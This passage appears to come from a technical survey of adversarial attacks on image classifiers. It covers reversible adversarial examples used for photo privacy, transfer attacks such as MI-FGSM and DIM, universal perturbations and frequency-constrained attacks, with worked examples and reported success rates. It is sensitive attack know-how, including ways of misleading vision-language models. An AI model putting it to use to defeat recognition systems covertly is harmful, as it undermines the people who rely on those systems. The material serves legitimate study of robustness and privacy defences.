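The first rule empties level 130, so any pixel there afterwards must carry a 1. The receiver reads a 1 from every 130 and a 0 from every 131, then restores the row exactly by adding one level to every pixel at 130 or below. The receiver also needs *a*, so the sender stores it in a few reserved pixels and hides their old values along with the message. Pixels already at 0 cannot go lower and need separate treatment.

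No pixel changes by more than one level, so the PSNR is at least 48.1 dB. The embedding capacity, the number of bits the image can carry, equals the number of pixels at level *a*. Half the pixels are at that level here, but in a photograph the share is usually small.

Prediction-error expansion makes more room for hidden data by using the similarity between neighbouring pixels. The sender predicts each pixel from its neighbours, doubles the prediction error and adds the bit to be hidden. If the prediction is 100 and the pixel is 102, the error is 2. To hide a 1, the sender changes the error to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and the pixel to 105. The receiver makes the same prediction, finds an error of 5, reads a 1 because 5 is odd, and recovers the original error as (5 − 1)/2 = 2. A badly predicted pixel would change a lot, so these methods usually embed only where the error is small. One pass can hide at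 most one bit per pixel value.

### Hiding the perturbation in the attacked image

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Adversarial Examples*, proposed the basic procedure:

1. Attack the original image and save the adversarial image in whole pixel levels.
2. Hide the perturbation in the adversarial image. The result is the reversible adversarial example.
3. To restore the original, extract the hidden data, which also returns the adversarial image exactly.
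4. Subtract the perturbation from the adversarial image.

In the three-pixel example, the last step subtracts the perturbation (−15, +7, −4) from the saved adversarial image (113, 135, 124) and returns (128, 128, 128). However, the image is too small to hold the perturbation. A change between −15 and +15 can take 31 values and needs about five bits, so the three changes need about 15 bits, but the image can carry only three bits at one bit per pixel.

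Embedding can also undo the attack. The saved image has a score of −1, so if embedding raises *a* by one level, the score becomes 1 and the correct label is restored. If embedding can move every pixel by one level in either direction, it can raise the score by up to 3.5. The attack would first have to push the score below −3.5 to ensure that the image stays misclassified.

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on 10,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. They embedded the perturbations with recursive histogram modification, an efficient variant of histogram shifting that uses the steps of a compression program to pack in the data. Embedding reduced DeepFool's success rate from 98.75% to 84.24%, but reduced that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, with κ = 0, only from 99.43% to 95.77%. The network usually gave the same wrong label before and after embedding.

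An L2 version of BIM did worse. With a budget of 100 levels, or 0.39 on the 0-to-1 scale, its success rate fell from 48.45% to 28.39%. Larger budgets raised the success rate after embedding to as much as 76.17% but left more data to hide. Liu and colleagues concluded that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner suited the method better because their small perturbations need less data.

### Making the perturbation easier to store

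Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) changed the method considerably in a rewritten version of *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me*, which a journal published in 2023. In this version, they first measured how much data an image can hold by embedding longer and longer messages in 1,000 ImageNet images until no more would fit. The average capacity was about one bit per colour value, or roughly 270,000 bits for a 299×299 image.

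FGSM fits within this limit because each value changes by either +ε or −ε, which takes one bit to record. BIM's changes can also stop in between. Liu and colleagues estimate that BIM needs three bits per value at a budget of four levels, four bits at eight levels and five bits at 16 levels. (Whole-level changes from −4 to +4 have nine possible values, including zero, so the exact figure without compression is 3.17 bits.)

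To solve this, they divide the image into small tiles, called super-pixels, and change every pixel in a tile by the same amount. For BIM, they used tiles of three pixels at a budget of four levels, four pixels at eight levels and five pixels at 16 levels. Each choice reduces the requirement to about one bit per value. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, they enlarged the tiles until the data fitted.

There are two ways to make the perturbation uniform within each tile. Post smoothing runs the ordinary attack and then averages the changes in each tile. The published formula subtracts the adversarial average from the original average, which would flip the sign of the perturbation, so it presumably contains a misprint. In-the-loop smoothing gives each tile a single variable from the start and computes the gradient with respect to that variable, so the attack takes the restriction into account.

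Suppose pixels *a* and *b* of the three-pixel classifier form one tile and *c* forms another. FGSM with a budget of 26 levels darkens *a* and *c* and brightens *b*. Post smoothing averages −26 and +26 to zero, so only *c* changes, and the score falls from 38 to 25. With in-the-loop smoothing, the attack darkens all three pixels by 26 levels, because darkening both *a* and *b* by one level lowers the score by 2 − 1 = 1. The score then falls from 38 to −1.

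The rewritten version also adds encryption. Anyone who knows the data-hiding method can extract the hidden bits, so hiding alone does not restrict who can restore the image. The owner compresses the perturbation and encrypts it with the authorised classifier's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Liu and colleagues used RSA, but suggested that other schemes could give access to anyone who meets a stated condition, or release the image at a set time.

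They selected 100,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly and measured these success rates against the same network:

| Starting attack | Ordinary adversarial image | Reversible, post smoothing | Reversible, in-the-loop smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8 (no tiles) | 83.82% | 79.87% | – |
| BIM, ε = 4 | 96.71% | 73.84% | 81.01% |
| BIM, ε = 8 | 97.83% | 83.61% | 94.67% |
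| BIM, ε = 16 | 99.78% | 89.45% | 97.41% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 98.62% | 28.68% | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.20% | 81.43% | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 100 | 99.68% | 95.45% | – |

(In-the-loop smoothing took too long for the Carlini–Wagner attack.)

The Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 was the best choice in the first version and the worst in the second. The two experiments used different networks, but averaging the changes in each tile probably explains much of the decline. A minimal perturbation has no margin to absorb that averaging, and a larger κ provides one.

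Every image that Liu and colleagues restored matched its original exactly. Their method uses tiles to simplify the perturbation before adding it to the image, so the short record hidden in the image describes the perturbation completely. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2021) write in *Invertible Image Dataset Protection* that limited capacity prevents perfect restoration because the hidden copy of the perturbation is reduced. That would be true if the image still contained the full perturbation.

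### Disguising the original as the adversarial image

*Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a strong perturbation that is too large to embed in the adversarial image. For a picture of a giant panda attacked with Carlini–Wagner at κ = 100, the perturbation needed 316,311 bits, but the adversarial image could hold at most 114,986, so the receiver could not restore the original.

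This capacity is less than half the average that Liu and colleagues measured. They used unattacked images, and adversarial noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, which leaves less room for hidden data. A stronger attack can therefore create more data to hide while reducing the space available for it. Capacity also depends on the picture, because smooth areas hold more data than detailed ones.

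Yin and colleagues avoid recording the perturbation. They rearrange the original image until it resembles the adversarial one, and hide the instructions for reversing the rearrangement:

1. Divide both images into small blocks, such as 2×2 pixels, and compute the mean and standard deviation of each block.
2. Pair each original block with an adversarial block that has a similar standard deviation, and record the groups of similar blocks in a table.
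3. Add a constant to every pixel in the original block so that its mean matches that of its partner.
4. Rotate the block by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, whichever brings it closest to its partner, and put it in the partner's place.
5. Compress the table, and use reversible data hiding to embed it in the new image along with the constants and rotations.

Suppose an original block has the rows (100, 104) and (102, 106), and its partner has the rows (107, 109) and (103, 105). Their means are 103 and 106, so the method adds 3 to each pixel of the original block, giving (103, 107) and (105, 109). An anticlockwise quarter turn changes the rows to (107, 109) and (103, 105), which match the partner exactly. The receiver turns the block back, subtracts 3, and returns it to its original position.

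Real blocks seldom match this closely, so the result only approximates the adversarial image. In return, the amount of hidden data depends mainly on the number of blocks and hardly on the strength of the attack. The panda image required 105,966 bits of hidden data, a third of what hiding its perturbation would have required.

Yin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. They used their own run of Liu and colleagues' original method, which embeds the whole perturbation. Each entry gives the success rate and the PSNR relative to the original image:

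| Starting attack | No hidden data | Perturbation embedded | Image transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 4 | 73.84%, 37.7 dB | 35.22%, 22.6 dB | 70.80%, 30.8 dB |
| BIM, ε = 8 | 95.34%, 32.3 dB | 81.00%, 21.9 dB | 94.55%, 27.6 dB |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.98%, 44.7 dB | 52.73%, 26.2 dB | 81.02%, 33.6 dB |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 100 | 100%, 38.8 dB | 55.01%, 22.6 dB | 94.84%, 32.1 dB |
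| DeepFool | 98.35%, 51.0 dB | 84.19%, 40.2 dB | 54.68%, 34.4 dB |

(The published BIM budgets are 4/225 and 8/225, presumably misprints for 4/255 and 8/255.)

Embedding the hidden data can distort the image much more than the attack does. With Carlini–Wagner at κ = 100, the root-mean-square change was about 2.9 levels before embedding and 19 afterwards, while image transformation kept it to 6.3. The distortion from embedding also weakens the attack, which succeeded on every image beforehand. Afterwards, the network classified almost half of the images correctly.

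DeepFool gives the opposite result because its perturbations are so small that recording them takes less data than recording the instructions for image transformation. Embedding the perturbation raised the root-mean-square change from 0.7 levels to 2.5, while image transformation raised it to 4.8. DeepFool also stops just past the decision boundary, so the added distortion restored the correct label more often.

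The block transformation may add to the problem. It copies the average level of each adversarial block, but the fine pattern inside the block comes from the original picture. A perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 within a block has an average of zero, so the transformation could lose it completely.

Yin and colleagues' results support their claim that the strength of the perturbation doesn't limit the attack, but not their claim that it doesn't limit image quality. Doubling BIM's budget lowered the PSNR of the reversible image from 30.8 to 27.6 dB, below the 30 dB at which they expect people to notice distortion. The reversible image has to include the heavier perturbation to imitate the adversarial image faithfully.

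### Matching the attack to the method

A minimum-norm attack with little or no margin, such as DeepFool, works best when the owner embeds the perturbation directly. The original Carlini–Wagner results at κ = 0 also support this. Averaging over tiles or rearranging blocks is too crude for such small perturbations.

A stronger perturbation needs a more efficient method. Image transformation is one option, but Yin and colleagues compared it only with the original method, not with super-pixels. The published results for super-pixels are about as good. On Inception v3, Carlini–Wagner at κ = 50 and κ = 100 succeeded on 81.43% and 95.45% of images with super-pixels, and on 81.02% and 94.84% with image transformation. For BIM with a budget of eight levels, the success rates were 94.67% with in-the-loop smoothing and 94.55% with image transformation. Because the test images differed, these small gaps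 are weak evidence that either method is better.

FGSM is the easiest strong perturbation to store. Its reversible images lost between two and five percentage points in the tests on Inception v3, although FGSM is already a weak attack. An L0 attack might also work well, since the owner would only need to record the positions and changes of a few pixels.

Liu and Sakuma describe a design that perturbs only the brightness of the image, mainly in the region that influences the classifier most, and hides the record in the two colour channels. Keeping the record out of the brightness channel reduces its interference with the attack. The design tests the image again after each embedding and repeats the process until the finished image misleads the classifier.

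### Visible patches

The perturbation can also be conspicuous. An adversarial patch is a small square that can take any colours and misleads the classifier wherever it appears. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reversible Attack Based on Local Visible Adversarial Perturbation*, made such patches reversible by recording the part of the picture underneath. They compressed that part with the WebP image format and left the patch intact, using prediction-error expansion to embed the compressed data in the rest of the image, starting with the blue channel, then red, then green.

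The amount of data needed to restore the original image depends on the area of the patch, not on how strongly its colours differ from the original. On a 224×224 colour image, a patch covering 4% replaces about 6,000 colour values, or 48,000 bits before compression. The rest of the image has about 144,500 values, so the data would fit easily if each value stored one bit.

Their tests used 1,000 correctly classified images. These are the success rates on ImageNet, along with the PSNR between the patched image before and after embedding:

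| Patch size | Patch only | Covered area embedded | Image transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87.70% | 81.30%, 42.9 dB | 73.40%, 34.9 dB |
| 4% | 96.60% | 91.60%, 39.6 dB | 85.66%, 35.3 dB |
| 5% | 99.30% | 96.00%, 35.3 dB | 90.80%, 35.2 dB |
| 6% | 99.80% | 98.60%, 33.4 dB | 95.30%, 35.0 dB |

Embedding the covered area gave a higher success rate at every patch size, but its advantage in image quality disappeared as the patch grew, because a larger patch means more data to hide and a smaller area to hide it in. The PSNR measures only the damage from embedding and excludes the visible patch. The patch may make the method unsuitable for someone sharing holiday photographs.

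### Invertible networks

A neural network can also learn to make the adversarial image and reverse the process. Chen, Zeng and colleagues built such a system, called RAEG, from layers that have exact inverses. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and changes the first using functions of the second:

x₁′ = x₁ · exp(θ(x₂)) + φ(x₂)

The functions θ and φ can be ordinary neural networks. Anyone who has x₁′, x₂ and the two functions can recover x₁ by subtracting φ(x₂) from x₁′ and dividing the result by exp(θ(x₂)). After computing x₁′, the layer uses it to change x₂ in the same way. Running all the layers backwards turns the protected image back into the original.

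RAEG trains this network to mislead four known classifiers while keeping the image close to the original. During training, it also simulates noise, blurring, resizing, cropping and JPEG compression, so that the protected image still misleads the classifiers after these changes. On Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy was 94.8% on the originals, 6.8% on the protected images and 94.1% on the restored ones.

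The restored images are close but not exact copies of the originals, with a PSNR of roughly 40 dB, or a typical error of 2.5 intensity levels. The network's layers are invertible in exact arithmetic, but saving the protected image rounds its values, and the rounding error passes through the inverse network. The protected images have a PSNR of about 27 to 29 dB, so they are more distorted than most of those made by image transformation.

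*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CloakDiff, a method that moves further from the original idea of recording a perturbation. It is designed to mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and might infer someone's age or income from a photograph. CloakDiff edits the picture with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. At each step, it uses gradients to push the picture's representation in another network, CLIP, towards that of an unrelated image, and to disrupt the links between parts of the picture and words in its caption.

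The edit does not produce a compact perturbation that CloakDiff could record, so CloakDiff uses an invertible network to hide the entire original picture inside the edited one. Lu and colleagues call the recovery lossless, but they report a PSNR of 44.37 dB, which corresponds to an error of about 1.5 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, whereas an exact copy would have an infinite PSNR.

Even that figure appears to describe images before rounding. After conversion to lossless PNG files, the PSNR fell to 36.35 dB, or an error of 3.9 levels, probably because the conversion rounded pixel values to whole levels. A copy like this is good enough to look at, but not for someone who needs the exact file as evidence.

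Hiding the original image in the protected one barely affected the protection. Lu and colleagues compared a model's captions for the original and protected images using BLEU-1, which measures how many words the captions share. A lower score means better protection. LLaVA's captions scored 53.04 before they hid the original and 53.09 afterwards. An earlier reversible method, DP-RAE, scored 72.48.

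CloakDiff reduced the private information that models could infer, but did not eliminate it. Lu and colleagues asked three models about sex, income, education, occupation and marital status. The average score across all 15 combinations of model and attribute fell from 0.31 to 0.19, or about 41%, slightly less than the 45% they state. MiniGPT-4 scored slightly higher on marital status with the protected images.

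RAEG and CloakDiff restore the original image with an inverse network, so neither needs a separate record of the perturbation. However, anyone who obtains a copy of that network can restore every image it has protected. Encrypting each perturbation for a particular recipient gives the owner more control.

### Classifiers the owner has never seen

The owner usually does not know which classifier will examine a published image, so white-box success rates overstate the protection. Liu and colleagues built reversible images with Inception v3 and tested them on three other networks, including an adversarially trained Inception v3.

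| Starting attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 79.87% | 48.28% | 50.54% | 50.12% |
| BIM, ε = 8, in-the-loop | 94.67% | 35.31% | 30.73% | 25.57% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 100 | 95.45% | 1.12% | 0.85% | 0.34% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack had the best white-box result but gave almost no protection against other networks. Even without hidden data, its images had fooled those networks only 0.94% to 2.33% of the time, so data hiding was not the main reason for the weak protection. FGSM did best, but the networks still labeled around half of its images correctly.

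*DP-TRAE* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a perturbation designed to transfer between networks with a compact way of storing it. It changes all three colours of a pixel by the same amount, and with a budget of eight levels that amount can only be −8, −4, 0, +4 or +8. Recording one of these five values takes at most 2.3 bits per pixel on average, compared with 12.3 bits if each colour could change independently by any whole number from −8 to +8. Huffman coding, which gives shorter codes to more common values, reduces the total further.

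They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using one surrogate network at a time and tested the results on ten networks. These are the average success rates on the nine networks other than the surrogate:

| Surrogate | Perturbation embedded | Image transformation | DP-RAE | DP-TRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.4% | 24.4% | 37.6% | 63.7% |
| Inception v3 | 5.7% | 10.1% | 19.5% | 39.1% |
| VGG-16 | 15.0% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 36.9% |

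DP-TRAE clearly did best, but much of the gain probably came from better transfer methods, not only from the new way of storing the perturbation. Even with the best surrogate, more than a third of the attacks on unfamiliar networks failed. DP-TRAE's images had a PSNR of 31.1 dB, so the owner also loses some image quality in exchange for the improvement.

DP-TRAE has a second phase for cases where the owner can query the unfamiliar classifier. It tries changes to blocks of pixels, keeps those that lower the probability of the correct label, and concentrates on the areas where changes have worked best. With up to 1,000 queries and a starting perturbation built on three surrogates, it succeeded against DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images. It also misled the image-recognition service of the Chinese company Baidu on 92% of 50 images. Someone hiding photographs from an unknown data collector cannot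 test the classifier in advance, so these results do not apply to that case.

Du and colleagues report a recovery rate of 100%, meaning that the network classified every restored image correctly. The restored images had a PSNR of 48.94 dB, so they were not exact copies. The data-hiding method may explain part of the error. DP-TRAE stores its data in the lowest bit of each pixel value, and this destroys the old bits unless DP-TRAE saves them elsewhere.

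Visible patches transfer better than most faint perturbations. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attacked one network with a 4% patch, and success rates on other networks ranged from 43.0% to 76.4%. These rates are useful for disrupting a large data collection, but the attack could easily fail for a person who wants to keep one particular photograph private.

### After recompression

The first paper proposed reversible adversarial examples for social networks and online storage. Recompressing or resizing an upload on these services may let the classifier recognise the image again, and may also prevent the owner from restoring it.

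Chen, Zeng and colleagues tested the first problem for RAEG and the earlier methods. These are ResNet-50's accuracies on protected Mini-ImageNet images, so a lower figure means better protection:

| Method | Unprocessed | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 50 | Resized | After the ComDefend denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM perturbation embedded | 19.2% | 48.8% | 81.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner perturbation embedded | 43.4% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
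| Image transformation, from BIM | 57.2% | 58.6% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 75.5% |
| RAEG | 6.8% | 8.2% | 17.1% | 11.7% | 9.9% |

Mild compression removed almost all of the protection from the Carlini–Wagner images. RAEG did far better, partly because it was trained with compression and with ResNet-50 as a target. Its advantage was smaller on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, where JPEG compression at quality 50 raised ResNet-50's accuracy on RAEG's images from 47.9% to 75.2%, compared with 69.3% for image transformation.

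DP-TRAE also kept a success rate of 82.3% after JPEG compression, although Gaussian blurring reduced it to 50.7%.

After JPEG compression, an adversarial image may still mislead classifiers even though its owner can no longer restore the original. Exact reversible data hiding requires every marked pixel to keep its level. In the ten-pixel example, if compression changes a marked pixel from 130 to 131, the receiver reads a 0 instead of a 1. Because the owner has compressed and perhaps encrypted the message, one wrong bit can make much of it unreadable. Storing data in the lowest bits has the same weakness.

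Invertible networks fail more gradually. After JPEG compression, CloakDiff's restored images had a PSNR of 30.29 dB, an average error of about 7.8 levels. This is nearly as large as the change FGSM makes with a budget of eight levels. The restored picture would still be recognisable but less detailed.

Exact methods therefore suit files that stay unchanged between the owner and the authorised user, such as a downloadable dataset. Xing, Tian and colleagues (2025) designed *RAEncoder* to protect such datasets without needing labels, whereas earlier methods relied on well-labelled images. A person who uploads photographs to a site that recompresses them would do better to keep the originals.

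### Recovering the label without the hidden data

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the hidden perturbation, but they may not need the perturbation to find the image's correct label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) recovers that label by attacking the adversarial image again, lowering the classifier's confidence in the wrong label until the label changes. This works best on minimal perturbations, which a small change can usually undo.

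In the three-pixel example, the saved adversarial image has a score of −1. Moving each pixel by one level against the wrong class gives (114, 134, 125), with a score of 2.5 and the correct label. The outsider needs neither the hidden data nor the original image to do this. Since the example has only two classes, anyone who knew the image was adversarial could also have inferred the correct label without moving any pixels.

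Morimoto and colleagues identify two cases that are harder to reverse. Some black-box attacks leave the image further from the boundary, and a targeted attack may target a class to which the network originally assigned a very low probability. In either case, crossing the nearest boundary may lead to a third class.

Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, use a different clue, the wrong label itself. Untargeted attacks often turn one class into another predictably, so an outsider can learn from earlier results which original class usually leads to each wrong label. For example, if most attacked images labelled "wolf" originally showed huskies, "husky" is a good guess for the next one. They use "reversible" to mean recovering the original label, not the original pixels.

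An owner could remove that pattern by choosing a random target class for each image, and resist a second attack by making the classifier score the wrong class far above the others. Both precautions usually require a larger perturbation, which is more visible and harder to store.

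## Other changes made to a white-box perturbation

Most other variants keep PGD's loop and change one part of it. Changing the gradient can make the perturbation work on networks the attacker cannot access. Running the loop over many images can produce one perturbation that works on most of them. Changing the constraint can make the perturbation harder to see.

### Momentum

BIM follows the newest gradient at every step, so it reacts to every small bend in the surrogate's loss. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum of gradients and take the sign of that sum:

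```
g ← μ · g + ∇ₓL(x + δ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x + δ, y)‖₁
δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
```

The sum g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm puts them all on the same scale, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum carries over. The attack, called MI-FGSM, is the same as BIM when μ = 0 and gives every past gradient equal weight when μ = 1. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, and the attack fooled other networks most often when μ was about 1.

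Suppose the bent three-pixel classifier is the surrogate and the original linear classifier is the unseen target. With the margin loss, a budget of 12 and three steps of four levels, both attacks brighten *b* to 136 in their first two steps. At 136, the surrogate's derivative for *b* has changed sign, so BIM goes back to 132. The momentum attack with μ = 1 continues to 140 because the two earlier gradients outweigh the new one.

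| Attack | Image | Score on the surrogate | Score on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | (116, 132, 116) | 5.6 | 4 |
| MI-FGSM | (116, 140, 116) | 10.4 | −4 |

Momentum does worse on the surrogate, but only its image misleads the target. It ignored a bend that the target doesn't have.

Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. BIM and MI-FGSM, each run for ten steps, succeeded on every image. When the perturbed images were tested on Inception v4, which the attacks had not used, the success rate was 22.8% for BIM, 28.2% for FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Taking more steps lowered BIM's success rate on other networks but not MI-FGSM's.

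They attribute the gain to steadier steps, which help the attack escape peaks that exist only in the surrogate's loss. They also note that these steps increase the perturbation's L2 norm, which may help by itself. In the three-pixel example, the norm rises from 17.4 to 20.8 levels under the same L∞ budget.

### Transformed images and several surrogates

An attacker can also compute the gradient on altered copies of the image:

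g = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(Tᵢ(x + δ), y)

Each Tᵢ is a transformation, and backpropagation through it gives the gradient for the untransformed pixels. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image afresh at each step. Other methods scale the pixel values, mix in a little of another picture, or shuffle and rotate blocks of the image. A perturbation that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's filters gains little from averaging over these transformations, so the search favours more general patterns.

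Using several surrogates has a similar effect. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and attacked the combination with MI-FGSM. The images misled a fourth network, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time. Averaging probabilities gave 83.3%, and averaging losses gave 81.9%. With only one of the three as the surrogate, the rate was 53.6% to 69.8%.

Networks trained on adversarial examples from other models were harder to mislead. Even when the perturbation was built on six surrogates, its success rate on the remaining network was at most 40.3%. Dong and colleagues compare the perturbation to a model and the surrogates to its training data. By this analogy, a perturbation built on one surrogate can overfit to it.

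### The 2026 transferability benchmark

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 100 transfer attacks. Its standard test uses a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The targets are three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences, including an adversarially trained network and DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model.

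These are the success rates for six untargeted attacks. MEF looks for flat, wide peaks in the loss, and OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations. The last column is the average over all 12 targets, without the surrogate:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | DiffPure | Average of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 15.8% | 28.7% |
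| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 33.1% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 19.9% | 45.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 44.3% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 88.9% | 90.4% |

BIM succeeded twice as often as FGSM on the surrogate but less often on each of the 12 targets. FGSM succeeded more often on VGG-16 than on the surrogate. The five iterative attacks all had success rates above 98% on the surrogate, but their average success rates on the other models ranged from 21.7% to 90.4%.

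Success on the surrogate can't distinguish between these attacks because an attack can succeed there either by changing patterns that many networks use or by exploiting a small irregularity in the surrogate's decision boundary. Only changes to the shared patterns are likely to mislead another network. Once an attack succeeds on nearly every image, its success rate on the surrogate gives no further information about which kind of change it made.

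Success rates on the adversarially trained network were 39.7% for BIM, 40.6% for MI-FGSM and 60.9% for OPS. These rates include every wrong label, even those the network would give without an attack, so most of BIM's 39.7% probably comes from ordinary errors.

Choosing or retraining the surrogate can matter as much as changing the attack. The DRA method fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely. It reached 70.8% on the adversarially trained network, more than OPS did.

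Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than an older method, VMI-FGSM, and blame unfair comparisons in earlier work. But their own comparison doesn't equalise computation. Many of the strongest attacks average gradients over several copies of the image at each step, while BIM computes only one gradient.

Targeted attacks transfer much less well, even with 300 steps. One of them, SU, produced the chosen label on every image for ResNet-50 but on only 0.9% for ViT. The best average came from L2T, which learns which transformations to apply as it runs. It reached 41.5% on ViT but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network. (Wang and colleagues name a different attack, Everywhere, as the best, but its average in their table is 41.3%, compared with 56.6% for L2T.)

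### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern v that changes the labels of most images when an attacker adds it to them. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, distinguish this from transferability, which is about working on other models. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by adding up DeepFool steps:

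```
v ← 0

repeat until v changes the target share of labels:
    for each image x in the set:
        if label(x + v) = label(x):
            Δ ← DeepFool's perturbation for x + v
            v ← projection of v + Δ onto ‖v‖ ≤ ε

return v
```

In the linear three-pixel example, the grey image has a score of 38, so the first step makes v about 16.6 levels long. Adding v to a second image with a score of 50 lowers its score only to 12, so the next step lengthens v to 21.8 levels. The direction of v stays the same because the gradient is the same for every image. Images that the classifier already puts in the other class only move further into it. In a deep network, the gradient's direction varies between images, so one step can partly undo another.

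Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested the result on the 50,000 validation images. Their fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The budgets were 10 levels for L∞ and 2,000 levels for L2, or about five levels per value on a 224×224 image. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) later built universal perturbations without any training images, using the same L∞ budget:

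| Network | L2 budget | L∞ budget | L∞ budget, no training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | – |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 81.6% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 47.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 43.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | – |

A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation images. The patterns also worked on other networks, and the one for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on the other five.

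To find out why one pattern works on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. The directions of these perturbations were strongly correlated and lay mostly in a small part of image space. On CaffeNet, a random vector with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed about 10% of the labels, while a random vector of the same length chosen from the 100 most important of these directions changed nearly 38%. The full algorithm does better because it searches for a good direction instead of picking one at random.

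Training on universal perturbations gave only limited protection. After VGG-F was trained for five more passes through the data, with such patterns added to half the images, a new pattern computed against the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%.

Later methods often replace the DeepFool steps with gradient steps averaged over small batches of images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) builds on this approach and also adjusts the model and the images in inner loops of ten steps each. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) reports improvements of more than 15% on two VGG networks. GoogLeNet was the least sensitive network in its tests, whereas the original results had suggested VGG-19, so the earlier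 ranking depended partly on the attack. The paper also combines the added pattern with a slight spatial distortion of the image, which raised the fooling rate further.

Methods that need no images have also continued to develop. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) tests one on nine ImageNet networks.

### Less visible changes

An attacker can replace the usual norm with a measure that is closer to what people notice. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, penalise changes to the low frequencies of an image. Their attack, SSAH, solves

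minimise λ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₁ + max(similarity to the original − similarity to another image, 0)

The similarities compare the network's internal features, and the other image is the least similar one in the batch. The attack therefore needs no labels. (The formula omits weights that adjust the two similarities during the run.)

The function φ keeps only the low frequencies. With the Haar wavelet that Luo and colleagues used, it replaces each pixel in a 2×2 block with the block's average. Changes that cancel out within a block therefore add nothing to the penalty. Raising all four pixels by 8 levels raises each averaged pixel by 8, which adds 32 levels to the sum before multiplication by λ. The penalty therefore pushes the attack towards fine patterns.

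They measured the effect on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. FID compares the features of the original and altered images in an Inception network, and lower values mean that the two sets are more alike:

| Attack | Success | L2 | FID | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAH without the frequency penalty | 98.56% | 2.34 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 3.90 | 0.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 99.27% | 1.51 | 12.14 | 0.67 |

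The penalty removed 94% of the low-frequency change, but it lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point and increased running time by 7%. The comparison with Carlini–Wagner is less fair because Luo and colleagues set κ to 40, which enlarges the perturbation. The L2 column may also contain squared norms. It lists 54.97 for PGD at a budget of 8/255, while the largest possible norm at that budget on a 224×224 image is 12.2.

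A practical drawback of fine patterns is that halving an image's width and height by averaging 2×2 blocks removes exactly the changes that add nothing to the penalty. The penalty also doesn't prevent a checkerboard pattern in a clear sky, although the perturbations that Luo and colleagues show lie mostly along edges and in textured areas.

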